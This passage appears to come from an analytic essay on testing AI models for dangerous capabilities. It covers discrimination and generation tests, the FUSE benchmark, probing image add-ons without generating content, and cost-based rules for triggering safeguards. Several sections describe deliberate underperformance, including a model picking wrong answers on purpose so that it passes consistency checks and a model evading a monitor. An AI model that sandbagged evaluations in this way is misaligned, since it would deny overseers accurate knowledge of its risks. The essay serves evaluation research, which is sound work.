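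To check whether an answer is a real attempt at the task, the tester changes the input. If a model answers "57" to 23 + 34, it should give a different answer to 24 + 34 and the same answer to "the sum of 23 and 34". A model following an instruction to output 57 whatever the question would fail this check, even though its original answer was correct. The tester discards answers that aren't attempts, calculates the success rate on the rest, and repeats this under several conditions to find the highest rate.

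Discarding model B's 40 refusals in this way gives 58% again, and the remaining 60 questions may still not be typical. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. They also argue that training on human feedback mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks and leaves its success rate on those attempts about the same. An outside filter can also hide an ability the model still has, so a developer should test the model without its filters.

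This check can miss deliberately wrong answers. A model that works out the right option and then picks another may change its answer when the question changes and keep it when only the wording does. Its answers would then pass as sincere but failed attempts, and the tester would conclude that the model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that a behavioural check won't always be enough and that testers may have to examine a model's internal states.

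They also discuss a model that training has made so reluctant to do a task that no prompt can get it to try. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do something it never tries. One solution is to say a model can do the task only if an attempt is practically available, which they measure by the probability of outputs that would count as an attempt. This leaves open how low that probability can be before the model no longer counts as able to do the task. The question matters less for an open-weight model, because users could fine-tune a copy that does try.

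Under this account, discrimination has no special status. A model that can pick out a sound protocol may not be able to write one. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by the help a model can give or the work it can complete, so a high discrimination score matters only to the extent that it predicts that help or work.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) focuses on what test results predict. It argues that testers can treat a capability as a pattern of behaviour, without assuming that it exists inside the model as a hidden cause, and judge a test by how its results relate to those of other tests and to what people observe. Although this standard requires data on outcomes, it is the more practical one for safeguards because a developer needs to know what a score predicts, whether or not the model "really" has an ability.

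### When a low score is an upper limit

A low generation score can justify lighter safeguards only if the model couldn't do much better in use. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a test that must produce an upper limit on the risk a model poses in a particular setting. The developer defines the risk, builds a similar but safer task, elicits the best performance it can, and extrapolates from the result. An error at any stage can make the limit too low.

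Helpful-only training works well against behaviors that appear in many tasks. A general reluctance to do harm, for example, will probably show up during that training, which can then remove it. A model that underperforms only on a few important tests may keep doing so after the training. Fine-tuning on the tested task is a better remedy, but only if the model also underperforms on the training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model deliberately fails at just one of the test tasks, the training may have no effect on that failure.

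Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a model's full ability even when the model isn't deceptive. It often teaches a model to imitate people, whose methods may not suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so copying a person's approach could make them worse. Demonstrations of long tasks are expensive, so a developer may have too few. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can reward only the strategies that the model tries.

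Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were barely capable of strategic underperformance, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. That judgement is now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra could underperform when instructed to and mostly evade detection by OpenAI's monitor.

Redwood suggests one way to use discrimination as a supporting measure. If a model can recognise text it wrote itself, it could predict an expert's text accurately during fine-tuning but still perform badly when it has to write. Redwood therefore recommends comparing how well a model predicts good work with how well it produces it, and being suspicious if the gap grows. Some gap is normal, since models usually learn to verify facts before they can generate them, so the developer needs to compare it with the gap in earlier models and on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. An unusually large gap on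 hazardous tasks would be a good reason to distrust a low generation score and try harder to raise it.

### Testing without producing anything

For some kinds of output, even a test may be illegal. In the United States and elsewhere, trying to generate child sexual abuse material is a crime whatever the purpose, so a platform can't prompt a model to check whether it produces such material. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to classify the small add-ons that users share online to specialise image models, without writing a prompt or rendering an image. A program feeds random noise through the model with the add-on attached, then records and averages the model's internal activity. A classifier compares the result with those of add-ons of known types.

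The researchers worked through authorised organisations and never handled illegal images. The method detected every illegal add-on available for three image models (18, 34 and 74 add-ons). It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary add-ons for two of the models and 4.2% for the third. The samples are small, and a method with a true hit rate of 85% would detect 18 out of 18 about one time in 20. Even a low false-alarm rate would also produce many wrong flags on a large platform. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were illegal, a method that caught them all with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise about 1,100 flags, and only 9% of them would be correct.

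The method also held up against rescaling of an add-on's weights, which can hide how strongly its maker trained it without changing its function. In a test on adult content, rescaling lowered the AUC of a classifier based on the raw weights from 0.920 to 0.832, while the new method's AUC rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

It would be hard to do the same for biological weapons. Suriyakumar and colleagues detect whether someone used a particular kind of material to train an add-on, which is a narrower task than measuring what a general model can do. They also had confirmed examples to learn from, but no one has a collection of language models known to be capable of designing a dangerous pathogen, so a biology probe has to learn from substitutes such as exam questions.

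### Reporting several scores

A tester can report several scores instead of combining them into one. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 commercial models separate scores for knowledge, defence and harm in chemistry and biology. The knowledge score comes from 3,773 four-choice questions. The defence score measures how well a model resists an AI that presses it for hazardous help over five rounds, in 298 scenarios. The harm score measures how usable a model's answers to 200 open questions are when it complies, and *FUSE* reports it alongside the share of questions on which the model didn't comply. *FUSE* doesn't add the scores together because their units differ.

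Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge, but their defence scores were 89.9 and 60.2 out of 100. Much of that difference may come from filters around Opus 4. It returned empty replies in 68% of turns, and these counted as successful defence. In scenarios where it gave at least one visible reply, its score was 72.8.

Jin and colleagues also calculate expected harm, the harm score multiplied by the share of questions that a model answers. This measure is a poor trigger for safeguards, as is Dombrowski and colleagues' similar estimate, because it falls when a model refuses more often. GPT-5.5 got 79.5% of the chemistry questions right and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 44.0%, but GPT-5.5 had the lower expected harm (64.1, compared with 69.6), largely because GPT-3.5 Turbo never refused.

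FUSE has limits as a measure of danger. Only 304 of the knowledge questions concern specific hazards, though the models' ranking on those was similar to their ranking on the full set. The AI judge's harm scores averaged 18.4 points above those of three human experts, so Jin and colleagues use them only to compare models. The framework also leaves out long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

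A developer with a set of scores still needs to know what to do when the scores disagree. Gekker and colleagues advise settling, while designing the tests, what counts as crossing a threshold, because disputes do more damage after the results arrive. That means deciding in advance how to treat a model that scores high on discrimination but low on generation.

### A screen followed by a generation test

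An invented example shows how the costs affect that decision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A discrimination test used as a first screen is positive for 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones. A generation test is positive for 70% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Assume the two tests' results are independent within each group.

The screen flags 95 dangerous and 360 harmless models, so a positive result raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 21%. Of these models, an average of 28.5 dangerous and 342 harmless ones then test negative on the generation test, so a negative result lowers the chance to 7.7%. If B is 20 times C, the threshold for action is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the developer should still apply safeguards.

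The generation test can't change the decision for any model with a positive screen, because a positive result would raise the chance of danger to 79% and a negative one would still leave it above the 4.8% threshold. The test is more useful for models with a negative screen. Their chance of being dangerous is only 0.9%, but a positive generation test raises it to 11.5%. With these costs, the developer should run the generation test on the models that the screen cleared, which is the reverse of the usual order.

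The table compares five rules. Each rule's loss is B for every dangerous model it misses plus C for every harmless model it restricts, excluding the cost of testing.

| Apply safeguards if | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Cost if B = 20C | Cost if B = 10C | Cost if B = 5C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 900 | 900C | 900C | 900C |
| The screen is positive | 5 | 360 | 460C | 410C | 385C |
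| The generation test is positive | 30 | 45 | 645C | 345C | 195C |
| Either test is positive | 1.5 | 387 | 417C | 402C | 395C |
| Both tests are positive | 33.5 | 18 | 688C | 353C | 186C |

If B is more than 12 times C, the developer should act when either test is positive. If B is between about 7.7 and 12 times C, the developer should follow the generation test alone. If B is less than about 7.7 times C, the developer should act only when both tests are positive. Developers with identical results can therefore reasonably choose different triggers if they disagree about how large B is relative to C.

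The decision also depends on the developer's starting estimate. A positive screen followed by a negative generation test multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.75, so the final probability is close to that estimate. If only 5% of models were dangerous, the probability after these results would be 3.8%, and safeguards would no longer be worthwhile even if B were 20 times C.

A second test is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first, but real tests are unlikely to be independent, because a model that deliberately underperforms may do so on both. Suppose the five dangerous models that the screen misses are among the 30 that the generation test misses. Giving the generation test to the models that the screen cleared would then find no more dangerous ones and would add 27 false alarms. At B = 20C, the total loss from acting when either test is positive would be 487C, compared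 with 460C for the screen alone.

### Why the real error rates are unknown

No developer can fill in this table with real figures. Estimating a hit rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 80 models known to be dangerous. Developers have tested few frontier models in this way, many of those are versions of one another, and almost none has a confirmed outcome.

Developers may not observe those outcomes even if they wait. If a developer restricts a model and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless. Even when a model is released without restrictions, there may be no attack because no one capable of one tried. The Swedish mammography trial could follow women for two years and count the cancers that screening had missed, but developers have no similar way to count the dangerous models that passed their tests. Cybersecurity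 is a partial exception, because a working exploit confirms that a model can produce one.

Trials with human participants are the closest substitute, but they are slow and often too small. Hong and colleagues' trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success because so few people finished the core tasks. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

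The trial also shows how unreliable expert forecasts can be. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. This is a reason for caution about cut-offs based on expert surveys, including those OpenAI uses for its Critical biology tests.

Small trials can still influence a release. Beam's developer compared an early version of the model with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, by having novices use them to write plans for a hypothetical biological threat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the study had no statistically significant result, had an important outlier and involved no laboratory work, but concludes that neither model offers material help to novices. The study is weak support for that conclusion because such a small comparison could easily miss a real effect.

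Developers can learn something about error rates from models whose abilities they know. Redwood Research describes stress tests like the one by Hofstätter and colleagues, which check whether elicitation recovers a deliberately hidden ability. Researchers could give the same models discrimination tests and count how often each method finds the ability. Taylor and colleagues' warning about such models suggests that the results might be too optimistic. The results would also measure how well the tests detect ability, not how well a particular cut-off separates dangerous models from harmless ones.
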